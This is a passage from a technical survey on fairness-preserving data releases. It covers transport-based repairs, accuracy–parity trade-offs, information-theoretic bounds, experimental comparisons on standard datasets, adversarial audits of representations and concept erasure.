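which holds for every prediction u(X̃) because every function of u(X̃) is also a function of X̃. The argument then compares full independence with a fair prediction under the same distortion budgets, which are limits on how far the features and the target may move from their original values. Within a given budget, a holder who needs only one fair prediction can choose from more releases, and so can do at least as well.

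Whether it does strictly better depends on the budget. In the earlier example, two features, *a* and *b*, have a correlation of 0.8 in group 0 and −0.8 in group 1. Suppose the target is *a* plus noise with variance 1. The best prediction from the original features is *a*, which has the same distribution in both groups, so it needs no repair and its error is 1.

| Allowed average squared movement of the features | Best error with fully independent features | Error with a fair prediction only |
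|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | Full independence is impossible | 1 |
| Exactly 0.4 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 0.64 or more | 1 | 1 |

The barycenter maps move the features by 0.4 on average, the least that full independence requires. They mix b into the first released feature differently in each group, which raises the error to 1.2. If the features may move by 0.64 on average, the holder can keep a as it is and replace b with b − 0.8a in group 0 and b + 0.8a in group 1. The features are then independent of Z, and the error is 1 again. The over-regularisation argument therefore holds when the limit on movement is tight, but for a single known task with no limit, full independence adds no error.

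The tailored release gives less protection in return. If another user predicts a + b from the unrepaired features, the predictions have variance 3.6 in group 0 and 0.4 in group 1. Even users with the intended task may train a different model from the one the holder had in mind. Sohn and colleagues therefore look for conditions under which the fairness of the holder's model carries over to other models trained on the same data.

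### Partial transport and the Pareto frontier

A holder may accept some disparity in return for accuracy. Xu and Strohmer describe the best available trade-offs with three quantities:

- L is the root mean square difference between a model's predictions and the ideal ones.
- D measures the remaining disparity. Its square is the average squared Wasserstein distance between the prediction distributions of the groups of two randomly chosen people.
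- V is the value of L for the best predictions with full parity, so V² is the price of parity.

Their Theorem 4.1 states that every prediction satisfies

L + D/√2 ≥ V.

Equality holds when each ideal prediction moves the same fraction t of the way to its place in the barycenter. Then L = tV and D = √2(1 − t)V, so the frontier is a straight line.

For a single numerical target, the inequality follows from moving from the ideal predictions to full parity in two steps. The first step goes to some prediction f and has length L. The second goes from f to the barycenter of f's own group distributions and has length D/√2, because in one dimension distributions matched by rank behave like points in ordinary space, where the average squared distance to the mean is half the average squared distance between two randomly drawn points. Since the two steps end at full parity, their total length is at least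 V.

In the running example, V is √2 and the untouched predictions have D = 2.

| Fraction of the way, t | Mean squared error | Disparity D | Approved at a cut-off of 3, groups 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.1% and 37% |
| 0.25 | 1.13 | 1.5 | 1.4% and 32% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 4.8% and 27% |
| 0.75 | 2.13 | 0.5 | 9.9% and 22% |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 16% and 16% |

The line is straight in L, but the mean squared error grows with L². Removing the first half of the disparity therefore adds 0.5 to the error, and removing the second half adds 1.5. *Parametric Fairness with Statistical Guarantees* (2023) defines a prediction as approximately fair at level ε if its unfairness is at most ε times that of the ideal prediction, so removing half the disparity corresponds to ε = 0.5.

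The theorem can fail for three or more groups with several targets. One counterexample has three equal groups with two targets each. In each group the ideal predictions lie along a line through the origin, at angles of 0°, 60° and 120°, and their positions along the line follow N(0, 1). Then V is 0.71 and D/√2 is 0.58, so the untouched predictions, for which L = 0, violate the inequality. The theorem requires some scatter around the lines, but a little scatter barely changes these numbers. The inequality fails because the best matching between two of the groups conflicts with the best matchings to the third, so the distributions no longer behave like points in ordinary space. This conflict cannot occur with two groups or with a single numerical target.

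A data holder cannot move every user along this frontier by adjusting the targets alone. If it repairs the features fully and moves the targets halfway to the output of Algorithm 2, an attribute-aware model makes the predictions in the middle row of the table, but an attribute-blind model still predicts 1 + 2X̃, with an error of 3. To make the attribute-blind model more accurate, the holder has to leave some of the difference between groups in the features.

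If the holder moves the features of the running example only halfway to full repair and keeps the original targets, the best attribute-blind model has an error of 1.66, slightly below the 1.72 for unrepaired features. The gap between the groups' average predictions also falls, from 2.9 to 2. Full repair raises the error to 3, so in this example the entire loss of accuracy for an attribute-blind user comes from the second half of the repair.

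Moving along the frontier toward parity can also give similar people different predictions, which average error does not measure. In the running example, consider two people whose ideal prediction is 2, one from each group. Full parity predicts 5 for the person in group 0 and 1 for the person in group 1. Halfway along the frontier, the predictions are 3.5 and 1.5. In *On the (In)compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, Xu and Strohmer (2024) study this conflict between parity and individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar outcomes. A strict version of individual fairness limits the difference in outcomes to a fixed multiple of the difference in qualifications, so equally qualified people must receive equal outcomes. They show that, under mild assumptions, no point on the frontier with t above 0 meets this version unless the ideal predictions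 already satisfy parity. A looser version requires only that people within a distance ε of each other receive outcomes within δ, and they give conditions under which part of the frontier meets it.

### Lower bounds when base rates differ

For a yes-or-no target, the benchmark applies to predicted probabilities. Le Gouic and colleagues point out that it does not give the extra error rate of the decisions a user makes by applying a cut-off to those probabilities. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) bounds that error rate directly from the base rates, the share of each group with Y = 1.

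Suppose a classifier satisfies parity and accepts a share q of each group. If a share r_z of group z has Y = 1, at least |r_z − q| of its members must receive the wrong decision. Adding the two groups gives

error in group 0 + error in group 1 ≥ |r_0 − q| + |r_1 − q| ≥ |r_0 − r_1|.

In the Adult data as Zhao and Gordon prepared it, the base rates are 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women. Under parity, the two groups' error rates must therefore add up to at least 19.7%, so at least one group must have an error rate of 9.85% or more. This holds for every algorithm, however much data it has.

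The bound gives the groups equal weight whatever their size, and overall accuracy can hide errors in the smaller group. Women make up 33% of these records. A classifier that judged every man correctly and accepted 31% of women would satisfy parity with an overall error of only 6.4%, but all its errors would be about women.

If the acceptance rates may differ by up to Δ, the lower bound on the sum of the error rates falls to |r_0 − r_1| − Δ. Real classifiers can be far above this bound. In one setting of their experiment, the acceptance rates differed by 2.8 percentage points, so the bound was 16.9%, but the error rates added up to 36%.

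The bound follows from parity alone, so it does not distinguish among the three constraints for attribute-blind models. An attribute-aware model trained on the original target can avoid the bound, again by violating parity.

Zhao and Gordon also find that fair features can bring the groups' error rates closer together. Their upper bound on the difference in error rates shrinks as the groups' feature distributions become more alike, but it grows with the noise in the labels and with how often the groups' best decision rules disagree. Fair features therefore help only if people with the same released features mostly deserve the same decision in both groups.

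### Allowing a bounded leak

Another way to relax parity is to limit the information that the release reveals about Z. Zamani, Changizi and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint*, allow the mutual information I(X̃; Z) to be at most ε. They measure usefulness by I(X̃; Y), the information that the released features carry about the target, and prove that

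I(X̃; Y) ≤ H(Y | Z) + ε.

H(Y | Z) is the entropy of the target within the groups, the uncertainty about Y that remains once Z is known. X̃ can carry information about Y either through Z, which the leak limits to ε, or within the groups, where at most H(Y | Z) is available.

The bound is mild for the Adult base rates. The target, income, has an entropy of 0.80 bits, of which 0.77 remain once the group is known. A release with no leak could in principle carry up to 0.77 bits about income, and allowing a leak of 0.04 bits would be enough to remove the bound. The loss is severe when the target is nearly a copy of the attribute, because H(Y | Z) is then close to zero. The bound is exact when the target determines the attribute and the holder does not also have to compress the data heavily.

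These figures assume that the data holder can use Z to compute the release. Without Z, a release that satisfies parity exactly may contain nothing useful. Suppose a binary feature X equals 1 for half the population, and 30% of people with X = 0 and 60% of those with X = 1 belong to group 1. A holder who sees only X releases some value u, possibly with added randomness. For u to be independent of the group, 45% of the people who receive it must belong to group 1, as in the whole population, so exactly half of them must have X = 1. This holds for every released value, so the release is independent of X and useless for predicting any target. Zamani and colleagues prove the same for any feature with as many values as there are groups, provided that the table of group probabilities for each value is an invertible matrix. A holder who knows Z can avoid the problem by treating the groups differently,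 as the transport maps do.

Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund (2025), in *On Information Theoretic Fairness With A Bounded Point-Wise Statistical Parity Constraint*, ask how much a small leak helps a holder who sees neither Z nor Y. They limit the leak by requiring that, for each released value, the chi-squared distance between the group shares among people with that value and the group shares in the population be at most ε². For small ε, the maximum achievable information about the target grows in proportion to ε². The constant of proportionality comes from the largest singular value of a matrix built from the probabilities of Z and Y given X, so the holder needs to know these probabilities even though it cannot see individual values of Z and Y.

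The leaked information also grows with ε², so the two remain roughly proportional. In the binary-feature example, suppose that 20% of people with X = 0 and 80% of those with X = 1 repay their loans. When the leak is slight, each bit of information about the group then comes with about four bits about repayment. If the feature predicted the group better than it predicted repayment, the ratio would be below one.

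## Results on real datasets

Xu and Strohmer tested their method on four public datasets, always under the conditional-expectation constraint. Later experiments cover more models. One of them compares repairing the features alone with repairing the features and target together, but none compares all three constraints.

### Xu and Strohmer's tests

| Dataset | Rows reported | Features | Target | Groups |
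|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 162,805 | 16 | Income above $50,000 | Men and women |
| COMPAS | 26,390 | 7 | Violent reoffending | African-American and Caucasian defendants |
| LSAC | 20,454 | 9 | Law students' grade average | White and non-white students |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 97 | Crimes per 100,000 people | Communities above and below 30% African-American |

They trained logistic regressions and random forests on Adult and COMPAS, and linear regressions and a small neural network with three hidden layers of 32 units on LSAC and Communities and Crime. A second test on the crime data predicted 11 quantities at once, including house prices and rents, from 87 features. They describe the procedure as five-fold cross-validation, but they trained on half the rows and tested on the other half, except on LSAC, where they used 90% for training because one competing method was slow.

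The row counts for Adult and COMPAS look five times too large. The public training file for Adult has 32,561 rows, exactly a fifth of the 162,805 reported. The 26,390 reported for COMPAS is five times 5,278, and Calmon and colleagues' version of that dataset had about 5,000 records. Xu and Strohmer may have added up the rows from five runs, which would not affect the results. If they instead stacked five copies of the data before splitting it, about 94% of test rows would also have a copy in the training data. Random forests can memorise rows, so their accuracy would be overstated. The counts for the other two datasets match the training and test sizes of a single run.

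For classification, they measured accuracy by the AUC, which reflects how well a model ranks people with positive outcomes above people with negative ones. They measured disparity by "discrimination", which is the higher of the two groups' rates of positive predictions divided by the lower, minus 1. If a model accepts 10% of one group and 20% of the other, discrimination is 1. Other papers report the ratio itself, which is 0.5 or 2 in this example, and call it disparate impact.

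The regression experiments used mean squared error, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance (the largest gap between the groups' acceptance rates at any single cut-off), and the Wasserstein distance between the groups' predictions.

### Accuracy and disparity

On Adult and COMPAS, the fair representation brought discrimination close to zero with both types of model and kept the AUC relatively high. It had lower discrimination and a higher AUC than Calmon and colleagues' optimised pre-processing. Xu and Strohmer also tested *Learning Fair Representations*, a method by Zemel and colleagues that describes each person by their similarity to a set of prototypes. This method came close to the best available trade-off between accuracy and parity, but a data holder could not predict which point along that trade-off it would reach. Xu and Strohmer present these results in charts, without a table of values.

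Deleting the sensitive attribute removed much of the disparity on Adult, little on COMPAS or in predicting crime rates, and almost none when the model predicted 11 quantities at once. Xu and Strohmer conclude that Adult has little disparate impact, but they predicted income only from age, years of education and gender, which leaves out proxies for sex such as the "Relationship" column. Sohn and colleagues trained five types of model on a fuller version of Adult without gender. By their disparity scores, these models still predicted a high income for women at about 0.3 to 0.4 times the rate for men.

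For regression, Xu and Strohmer compared their method with Chzhen and colleagues' exact barycenter, which corrects a model's predictions after training. On LSAC, the exact barycenter did slightly better with the neural network and slightly worse with linear regression. Xu and Strohmer consider this consistent with their theory, since affine maps suit linear models. But both results reversed on the crime data, and they suggest that exact matching can overfit the training data. With such narrow margins and only five runs, chance could also explain the differences.

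These tests support the method for ordinary users who do not have Z. None of them gives a model both the fully repaired data and the true attribute, although protection against such models is the main reason to prefer the conditional-expectation constraint to the representation-only one.

### Run times

Xu and Strohmer measured run times on a 2019 MacBook Pro.

| Time in seconds | Communities and Crime | LSAC |
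|---|---|---|
| Fair representation | 3.7 | 0.81 |
| Exact barycenter, linear regression | 78 | 6,381 |
| Exact barycenter, neural network | 78 | 6,351 |
| Training the neural network, without any repair | 6.6 | 106 |

The fair representation took longer to compute on the crime data than on LSAC, although LSAC has ten times as many rows. This is probably because the crime data have 97 features and LSAC has only 9, and the affine maps require calculations with covariance matrices whose size grows with the number of features.

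On LSAC, the repair was almost 8,000 times faster than the exact barycenter, or about 60 times faster with neural network training included. The advantage grows when a user tries several models, because only the exact barycenter needs a new correction for each. At these speeds, ten neural networks would take about 17 minutes with the fair representation and 18 hours with the exact barycenter.

However, the slow times probably reflect the program more than the method. For a single numerical prediction, computing the exact barycenter only requires sorting each group's predictions and looking up ranks, which a laptop can do for 20,000 people in less than a second. The program's run time rose about 80-fold between the two datasets while the number of rows rose tenfold, and sorting time would grow much more slowly. The speed advantage is more convincing for several targets at once, where the barycenter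 can no longer be computed from ranks.

### Repairing the features alone or with the target

*Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation*, by Montesuma, Bendou and Gartrell, provides the closest available comparison of the constraints. They repaired either the features alone or the features and target together, using the same barycenter algorithm, and ran each test with three random seeds. The table gives accuracy, then the ratio of the groups' positive rates, which is 1 under parity.

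| Dataset and sensitive attribute | No repair | Features only | Features and target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 80.8%, 1.955 | 79.2%, 1.011 | 79.3%, 0.990 |
| Adult, race | 80.8%, 0.613 | 79.9%, 0.985 | 83.3%, 0.977 |
| Adult, gender and race | 80.8%, 2.130 | 79.2%, 1.031 | 84.8%, 0.905 |
| COMPAS, race | 67.4%, 1.973 | 65.9%, 1.018 | 66.6%, 1.050 |
| Credit, gender | 81.2%, 0.922 | 80.2%, 1.044 | 81.3%, 1.087 |
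| Law school, gender | 63.1%, 0.938 | 62.7%, 0.996 | 61.8%, 1.018 |

A seventh task was to predict crime rates. Repairing the features alone raised the mean squared error from 0.018 to 0.037 and reduced the gap between the groups' average predictions from 0.21 to zero. Repairing the target as well gave an error of 0.042 and a gap of 0.004.

The joint repair was more accurate on five of the seven tasks, while the features-only repair came closer to parity on six. Many of these differences are smaller than the variation between seeds. For example, the joint repair's accuracy on Adult with gender had a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points, but its average was only 0.1 points higher than the features-only repair's.

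Surprisingly, the joint repair reaches 84.8% accuracy on Adult, four points higher than without any repair. Accuracy may have been measured against repaired labels, which can be easier to predict than the original ones. Or the joint repair may have used the true targets of people in the test set to compute their features, which would give the model part of the answer. In either case, the result would understate how much accuracy the joint constraint loses when predicting real outcomes for new people.

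The choice of barycenter algorithm mattered more than the choice between the two constraints. On Adult with gender, the two repairs gave ratios of 0.990 and 1.011, while four other algorithms gave ratios from 0.926 to 1.462. On the crime data, one of these algorithms removed almost none of the gap. A more recent algorithm, in *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026), moved the ratio on Adult from 0.509 to 1.013 in a test that used only logistic regression. Error in estimating the barycenter can therefore cause more disparity than the choice of constraint.

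### Training several models on one release

Sohn and colleagues tested whether one transformed dataset works for models that the data holder did not choose. They used the Adult dataset and two sets of Californian census records, one for predicting employment and the other for predicting public health insurance. The sensitive attribute was gender in Adult and disability in the census records. They trained five models on each transformed dataset: a random forest, a support vector machine, a nearest-neighbour model, a neural network and a gradient-boosting model.

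Even without any repair, the disparity depends on the choice of model. Sohn and colleagues measure disparity by dividing each group's positive rate by the overall rate, subtracting 1 and adding up the absolute values. On the insurance data, this score was 0.94 for the random forest and 2.33 for the nearest-neighbour model. A data holder who tested only the random forest would have underestimated the disparity of the nearest-neighbour model.

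Their method is task-specific because it penalises dependence between the attribute and the predictions of a model the holder trains. They compared it with two data-wide methods: FairTabGAN, which generates synthetic records, and MultiFair, which blends records from different groups. They also tested Reweighing, which gives training rows different weights, and FairRR, which randomly changes labels to make a particular classifier fair.

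The task-specific method generally gave a slightly better trade-off between AUC and disparity. FairTabGAN usually lost more accuracy, and MultiFair covered a narrower range of disparity levels. FairRR worked well with the support vector machine and gradient boosting but failed badly with nearest neighbours. Reweighing did well with gradient boosting, but its level of fairness can't be adjusted, so it produces only one trade-off. This puts it at a disadvantage when Sohn and colleagues also score each method by the range of good trade-offs it offers.

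They then measured how much accuracy and disparity varied across the five models. Their method's results generally varied less than FairRR's but about as much as those of the data-wide methods. Compared with the data-wide methods, it therefore offered a better average trade-off, but its results were no more predictable for a data holder who does not know which model users will train. It also needs more computing power.

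This is limited evidence against full independence, because neither FairTabGAN nor MultiFair guarantees it. Sohn and colleagues' method did give a better trade-off than two repairs that aim to make the features independent of the attribute, with all three models they tried. But they tested these repairs only on a small artificial dataset with one feature, whose relation to the target was very different in the two groups.

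The results of Sohn and colleagues also show how much the choice of test labels matters. On the insurance data, letting the method change labels as well as features raised the neural network's AUC from 0.715 to 0.804 at the smallest permitted change to the features. The standard deviation of the disparity scores across models also fell, from 0.29 to 0.18. But the higher AUC measures how well the network predicts the changed labels, and they warn that training on changed labels can reduce accuracy on the original ones.

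They repeated the experiment with CelebA, a collection of face photographs. In one test, the holder's model predicted whether a person was smiling. Before the repair, it predicted a smile for 53.1% of women and 39.7% of men. The repair made women appear to smile less and men more. With the largest permitted change to the images, the rates were 51.1% and 42.7%, so the gap fell from 13.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

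In another test, on blond hair, Sohn and colleagues used equalized odds instead of parity and compared their method with FAAP, which alters images to make one existing model fairer. At one setting, FAAP reduced that model's disparity score by 0.19, but had no effect on average when they trained a half-width version of the model on the altered images. Their own method reduced the smaller model's score by 0.23, from 0.34. A release that makes the data holder's model fair may thus do nothing for a user's model, even when the two are similar.

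*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also tests several models on the same representations, using income data from Alabama with gender, race and age as sensitive attributes. It compares the raw features with representations from Zemel and colleagues' method, from a tool that removes linear correlation with the sensitive attribute, and from FairTFM, a model pretrained to produce fair representations of new tables. FairTFM gave competitive trade-offs with logistic regression, random forests and gradient boosting. The correlation tool worked best with logistic regression, because it leaves nonlinear relations that random forests and gradient boosting can use.

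Xu and Strohmer's affine maps can also leave differences between groups that flexible models can use. Their random forests showed near-zero discrimination on Adult and COMPAS, which suggests that this was not a serious problem there, but the experiments used few features. It could matter more in datasets with more features.

### The missing three-way comparison

A direct comparison would change only the target. The data holder would compute one set of repaired features and release it three times, once with the original target, once with the output of Algorithm 2, and once with labels redrawn from the pooled distribution. If the feature repair succeeds, the earlier theory gives the following predictions for users with plenty of data.

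| Released target | Constraint | Attribute-blind models | Attribute-aware models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Representation-only | Parity | Lower error, but the full original disparity |
| Algorithm 2 | Conditional-expectation | Parity, with the same or higher error | Near parity for linear models, possibly not for flexible ones |
| Redrawn | Joint | Parity, with the same error as the original target | Parity |

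The experimenter would train several types of model on each release, including linear models, random forests, gradient boosting, neural networks and nearest neighbours, once with Z and once without. The targets would be numerical in LSAC and in Communities and Crime, and yes-or-no in Adult and COMPAS.

The experimenter should fit all the maps on training rows only, apply the feature maps to new people without using their targets, and measure every error against the original targets. Measuring error against transformed targets could favour the release with the most predictable labels. The experimenter should also measure disparity across the whole distribution of predictions, not just at one cut-off. FairPrep, a benchmarking tool described in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025), already tests 99 cut-offs from 0.01 to 0.99 and trains a model on both the original and the transformed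 data.

Many repeated splits are necessary because the differences may be small. If half of the 5,278 COMPAS records form the test set, and a model's underlying acceptance rate is 50% in each of two equally sized groups, chance typically produces a gap of about two percentage points between the observed rates. Using the same splits for every release would cancel part of this noise. Repeating the experiment with 100, 1,000 and all training rows would show whether redrawn labels reduce accuracy mainly when data are scarce, as theory predicts.

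Two additions would test the joint constraint's advantages and drawbacks. Users could predict a different column, such as working hours from income and the remaining features, where only the joint constraint guarantees parity. A fourth release could transport features and target together, which would show how much accuracy users lose when the holder has to draw artificial targets for new people.

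If attribute-blind models trained on redrawn labels were as accurate as those trained on the original target, Xu and Strohmer's ranking of the constraints by accuracy would fail on real data as well as in theory. If the models trained on redrawn labels did clearly worse even with many rows, the likely cause would be errors in the holder's estimate of the pooled distribution.

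## Testing a representation before release

The guarantees above assume exact independence in the population, but a data holder must estimate its maps from a sample, and estimation errors can leave disparity in the transformed data. The holder should therefore test the transformed data on rows that were not used to fit the maps.

### One test for each constraint

The main tool is an adversary, a model trained to recover Z from the released data.

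To test the representation-only constraint, X̃ ⊥ Z, the holder trains an adversary to predict Z from X̃. If the adversary predicts better than chance on new rows, X̃ depends on Z and some attribute-blind model will violate parity. All three constraints require X̃ ⊥ Z, so the representation then fails all of them.

For the joint constraint, the adversary predicts Z from X̃ and Ỹ together. Testing them separately is not enough, because each can be independent of Z even when the pair determines it. For example, X̃ could be a fair coin toss, coded 0 or 1, with Ỹ equal to X̃ in one group and 1 − X̃ in the other.

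To test the conditional-expectation constraint, the holder fits two models of Ỹ, one from X̃ alone and one from X̃ and Z, and compares their squared errors on new rows. If adding Z lowers the error, people with the same X̃ have different average targets in different groups, so the pair reading fails. To test the weaker separate reading, the holder compares the distributions of the second model's predictions across groups. In the sign-reversal example, where Ỹ = ZX̃, adding Z lowers the error from 1 to 0 even though the predictions have the same distribution in every group.

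Both models must be flexible. In the earlier example, where the average target is X̃ in group 0 and X̃ + X̃² − 1 in group 1, adding Z does not reduce the error of linear regression, but it reduces the error by 0.5 for a model that can fit the curve.

The table gives the results that ideal models would produce in the running example.

| | Target unchanged | Algorithm 2 | Redrawn labels |
|---|---|---|---|
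| Best guess of Z from X̃ | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Best guess of Z from X̃ and Ỹ | 82% | 74% | 50% |
| Error in predicting Ỹ, without and with Z | 3 and 1 | 2.2 and 2.2 | 3 and 3 |

When the holder releases the original target, the repaired features add to the leak even though they reveal nothing about Z by themselves. The best guess of Z from Y alone is right only 73% of the time, compared with 82% when the features are also used. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this is unavoidable for a yes-or-no target that depends on a two-valued attribute. Features that are independent of Z but informative about the target must reveal something more about Z to anyone who knows the target.

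They also show how an audit can miss this extra leak. They repaired numerical summaries of chest X-rays to hide whether a patient had a chest tube, while keeping them useful for diagnosing a collapsed lung. The diagnosis alone predicted the tube with an AUC of 0.886, and an adversary with only the repaired summaries reached 0.804, so the summaries seemed to add nothing. Among patients with the same diagnosis, however, an adversary still reached 0.771. A holder who wants to know what the features reveal about the attribute beyond what the target reveals should therefore test within each value of the target. Removing this extra leak is a different goal from parity. The repair that He and colleagues propose for it leaves the features associated with the attribute, so it would fail the first test.

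### From an adversary's accuracy to a bound

The first test also limits how unfair any attribute-blind classifier can be. Suppose a classifier says yes when X̃ falls in a set A, and write P_z(A) for the share of group z in that set. The gap between the groups' positive rates is

|P₁(A) − P₀(A)|.

The largest value of this gap over all sets A is the total variation distance between the groups' features, written TV.

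Now use the same classifier as an adversary that guesses group 1 for a yes and group 0 for a no. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy in the two groups, is

½ [P₁(A) + 1 − P₀(A)] = ½ + ½ [P₁(A) − P₀(A)].

Every classifier is thus also an adversary, and a larger gap makes it a better one (after swapping yes and no if P₀(A) is larger). Taking the best set A on both sides gives

gap ≤ TV = 2 × (best balanced accuracy) − 1.

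If the best adversary has a balanced accuracy of 55%, no attribute-blind classifier can have a gap of more than 10 percentage points. A user could reach this limit by adopting the best adversary's guesses as decisions. The limit also applies to numerical predictions at every cut-off, but not to attribute-aware models, which can return Z.

An adversary's ordinary accuracy can hide a large gap between groups when one group is small. Suppose group 1 makes up 10% of the population, and a binary feature equals 1 for all of its members and for one sixth of group 0. Everyone with the value 0 belongs to group 0, as do 60% of people with the value 1, so the most accurate adversary always guesses group 0. It is right 90% of the time, the same as it would be without the feature. Yet a lender that approves everyone with the value 1 approves 100% of group 1 and 17% of group 0. The holder should give the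 groups equal total weight when training the adversary, and report balanced accuracy.

The bound still holds if AUC replaces balanced accuracy, because the AUC of the best possible score is never below the best balanced accuracy. The resulting limit, 2 × AUC − 1, is usually looser.

### Why a weak adversary proves little

The bound requires the best possible adversary, which guesses the group in which the person's X̃ is more likely. Finding this adversary requires knowing the distribution of X̃ in each group. A trained adversary can do no better, so its balanced accuracy gives only a lower bound on TV. A balanced accuracy of 55% shows that, sampling error aside, some user could produce a gap of about 10 points, but it does not rule out a gap of 60.

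Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021) demonstrated this in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, using the Adult data and three earlier methods: LAFTR, MaxEnt-ARL and Adversarial Forgetting. Each method trains its representation against an adversary until that adversary does badly. Balunović and colleagues then attacked the finished representations with different kinds of adversaries from those used in training.

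| Method | Accuracy of the adversary used in training | Accuracy of a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt-ARL | 50.0% | 85.2% |
| LAFTR | 72.1% | 84.6% |
| Adversarial Forgetting | 66.7% | 74.5% |

The new attacks were simple. The attack on LAFTR used a network with three layers of 200 units instead of one hidden layer of 8, and the attacks on the other two methods needed only a preprocessing step. MaxEnt-ARL had therefore achieved its perfect score of 50% because it was tested against one weak adversary, not because its features were independent.

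Sampling error also affects the result. With 1,000 test rows from each group, the balanced accuracy of an adversary that guesses at random has a standard error of 1.1 points, which corresponds to 2.2 points in the gap.

### Converting a limit on mutual information

Some methods limit the mutual information I between X̃ and Z instead. The earlier limit of √(I / (2p_z)) on the difference between one group's acceptance rate and the overall rate comes from Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation by relative entropy. The same inequality limits the gap between two groups. With two groups that make up shares p₀ and p₁ of the population, each group's distribution is compared with the overall one. The total variation distances are p₁ · TV for group 0 and p₀ · TV for group 1, so

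I ≥ 2p₀(p₁ · TV)² + 2p₁(p₀ · TV)² = 2p₀p₁ · TV²,

which gives

gap ≤ √(I / (2p₀p₁)).

When the two groups are the same size, I = 0.005 in natural-logarithm units gives the same 10-point limit as a balanced accuracy of 55%. If one group makes up a tenth of the population, the same I gives a limit of 17 points.

Pinsker's inequality bounds the gap almost exactly when X̃ reveals a little about everyone's group, but loosely when it reveals a lot about a few people. Suppose X̃ reveals the group of one person in ten with certainty and contains no information about the others' groups. With equal groups, the largest possible gap is 10 points, but I is 0.069, so the inequality only guarantees a gap of at most about 37 points.

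Zamani and colleagues limit the leak for each released value, which rules out such concentrated leaks. With two equal groups and ε = 0.1, group 1 must make up between 45% and 55% of the people with any given X̃, which again limits the gap to 10 points.

However, mutual information is no easier to measure than total variation. If the holder estimates it from how well a trained classifier predicts Z, a weak classifier again makes the estimate too low.

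### What matching means and covariances misses

Xu and Strohmer's affine maps equalise only means and covariances, so a data holder who uses them should check whether the groups' distributions still differ in shape. Suppose a feature follows N(0, 1) in group 0. In group 1, half the values form a narrow peak centred at −0.99995 and the other half form one centred at 0.99995, each with a standard deviation of 0.01. Both groups have mean 0 and variance 1, so the affine maps leave the feature unchanged even though its distribution differs between the groups.

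An adversary can guess group 1 whenever the feature is within 0.03 of −1 or 1. This rule correctly classifies 99.7% of group 1 and misclassifies 2.9% of group 0, for a balanced accuracy of 98%. A user could therefore produce a statistical parity gap of 97 points from features that pass every comparison of means and variances. Wider peaks reveal less about group membership, but with a standard deviation of 0.1 the best adversary still reaches a balanced accuracy of 88%.

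The holder can remove the difference by matching ranks or, with several features, by using the more general barycenter maps.

### Linear concept erasure

Researchers who study the internal representations of neural networks face a similar problem called concept erasure, which means removing an attribute from a list of numbers while changing the rest as little as possible. *LEACE* (2023) gives an exact solution for linear models. It proves that no linear model can predict Z better than a constant, under any convex loss, if and only if the features have the same mean in every group.

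One direction of the proof follows from convexity. A linear model's average loss is at least what it would be if everyone's features were replaced by their group's mean. If the group means are equal, the model would make the same prediction for everyone after this replacement, so on the original features it does no better than a constant.

The method rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, removes the directions that correlate with Z, and reverses the rescaling. Unlike the transport maps, it applies the same map to everyone, so the holder does not need to know a new person's group.

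This convenient method can discard useful information. The only feature in the running example correlates with Z, so the method replaces every value with the overall mean and leaves nothing to learn from. By contrast, the transport maps only shift each group by 1.

This method also protects less than the affine maps do. In the earlier example with correlations of 0.8 and −0.8, the group means already agree, so the method changes nothing, and the signs of the two values still identify the group about 80% of the time. The affine maps remove the difference in correlation.

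In the two-peak example, the theorem explains why a simple adversary finds nothing. Logistic regression on the feature fails because the means agree, and adding the squared feature as a second input does not help because its mean also agrees. But a decision tree can isolate the two peaks with four splits.

For linear models, the theorem guarantees only that the groups have equal average scores, so their approval rates at a cut-off can still differ. In the two-peak example, a lender that approves everyone whose feature is above 0.9 approves 18% of group 0 and 50% of group 1, even though its score is linear.

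He and colleagues measured how much information remains after linear erasure, using summaries of face photographs from four image models and 85 pairs of attributes. A linear adversary trained and tested on the rows used to fit the eraser always had an AUC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. A representation would pass this audit no matter how much nonlinear information remained. On new rows, linear adversaries had average AUCs of 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the image model, and small neural networks had average AUCs of 0.86 to 0.90.

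Newer methods try to protect against nonlinear adversaries. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) matches the groups' whole distributions instead of their means. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) remove nonlinear dependence gradually and track how much useful information is lost. They find that less is lost when the original representation comes from a more capable model.

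In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs it, with the attribute as a separate input. They prove that, under their assumptions, perfect reconstruction and independence in the population are together enough to stop every nonlinear adversary. A data holder with a finite sample still has to establish that independence, so the theorem does not replace a test.

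### Certificates for every later model

A certificate is an upper limit on the gap of every attribute-blind classifier that anyone could train on the release. According to *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022), a practical certificate should hold with high probability for the data holder's own finite sample, make no assumptions about the data distribution or the type of model, and give a useful limit on real datasets. The methods below meet these requirements to different degrees.

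In Fair Normalizing Flows, Balunović and colleagues give each group its own reversible neural network. Because the networks are reversible, a holder that knows the distribution of the original features can compute how likely any released value is in each group. It can then construct the best adversary directly and measure the adversary's accuracy on a sample. By their formula, estimating TV to within 0.05 with 95% confidence requires about 3,500 samples from each group.

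The holder can generate these samples from its own model of the data, so the model's accuracy is the greater difficulty. If the model of each group is within ε/2 of the truth in total variation (TV), the true TV exceeds the calculated one by at most ε, but the holder usually cannot compute ε. On Adult, the method gave an upper limit of 61.1% for any adversary's accuracy, and the strongest adversary trained reached 59.6%. That limit still allows a statistical parity gap of 22 percentage points. The same calculation would work for Xu and Strohmer's affine maps, which are also reversible.

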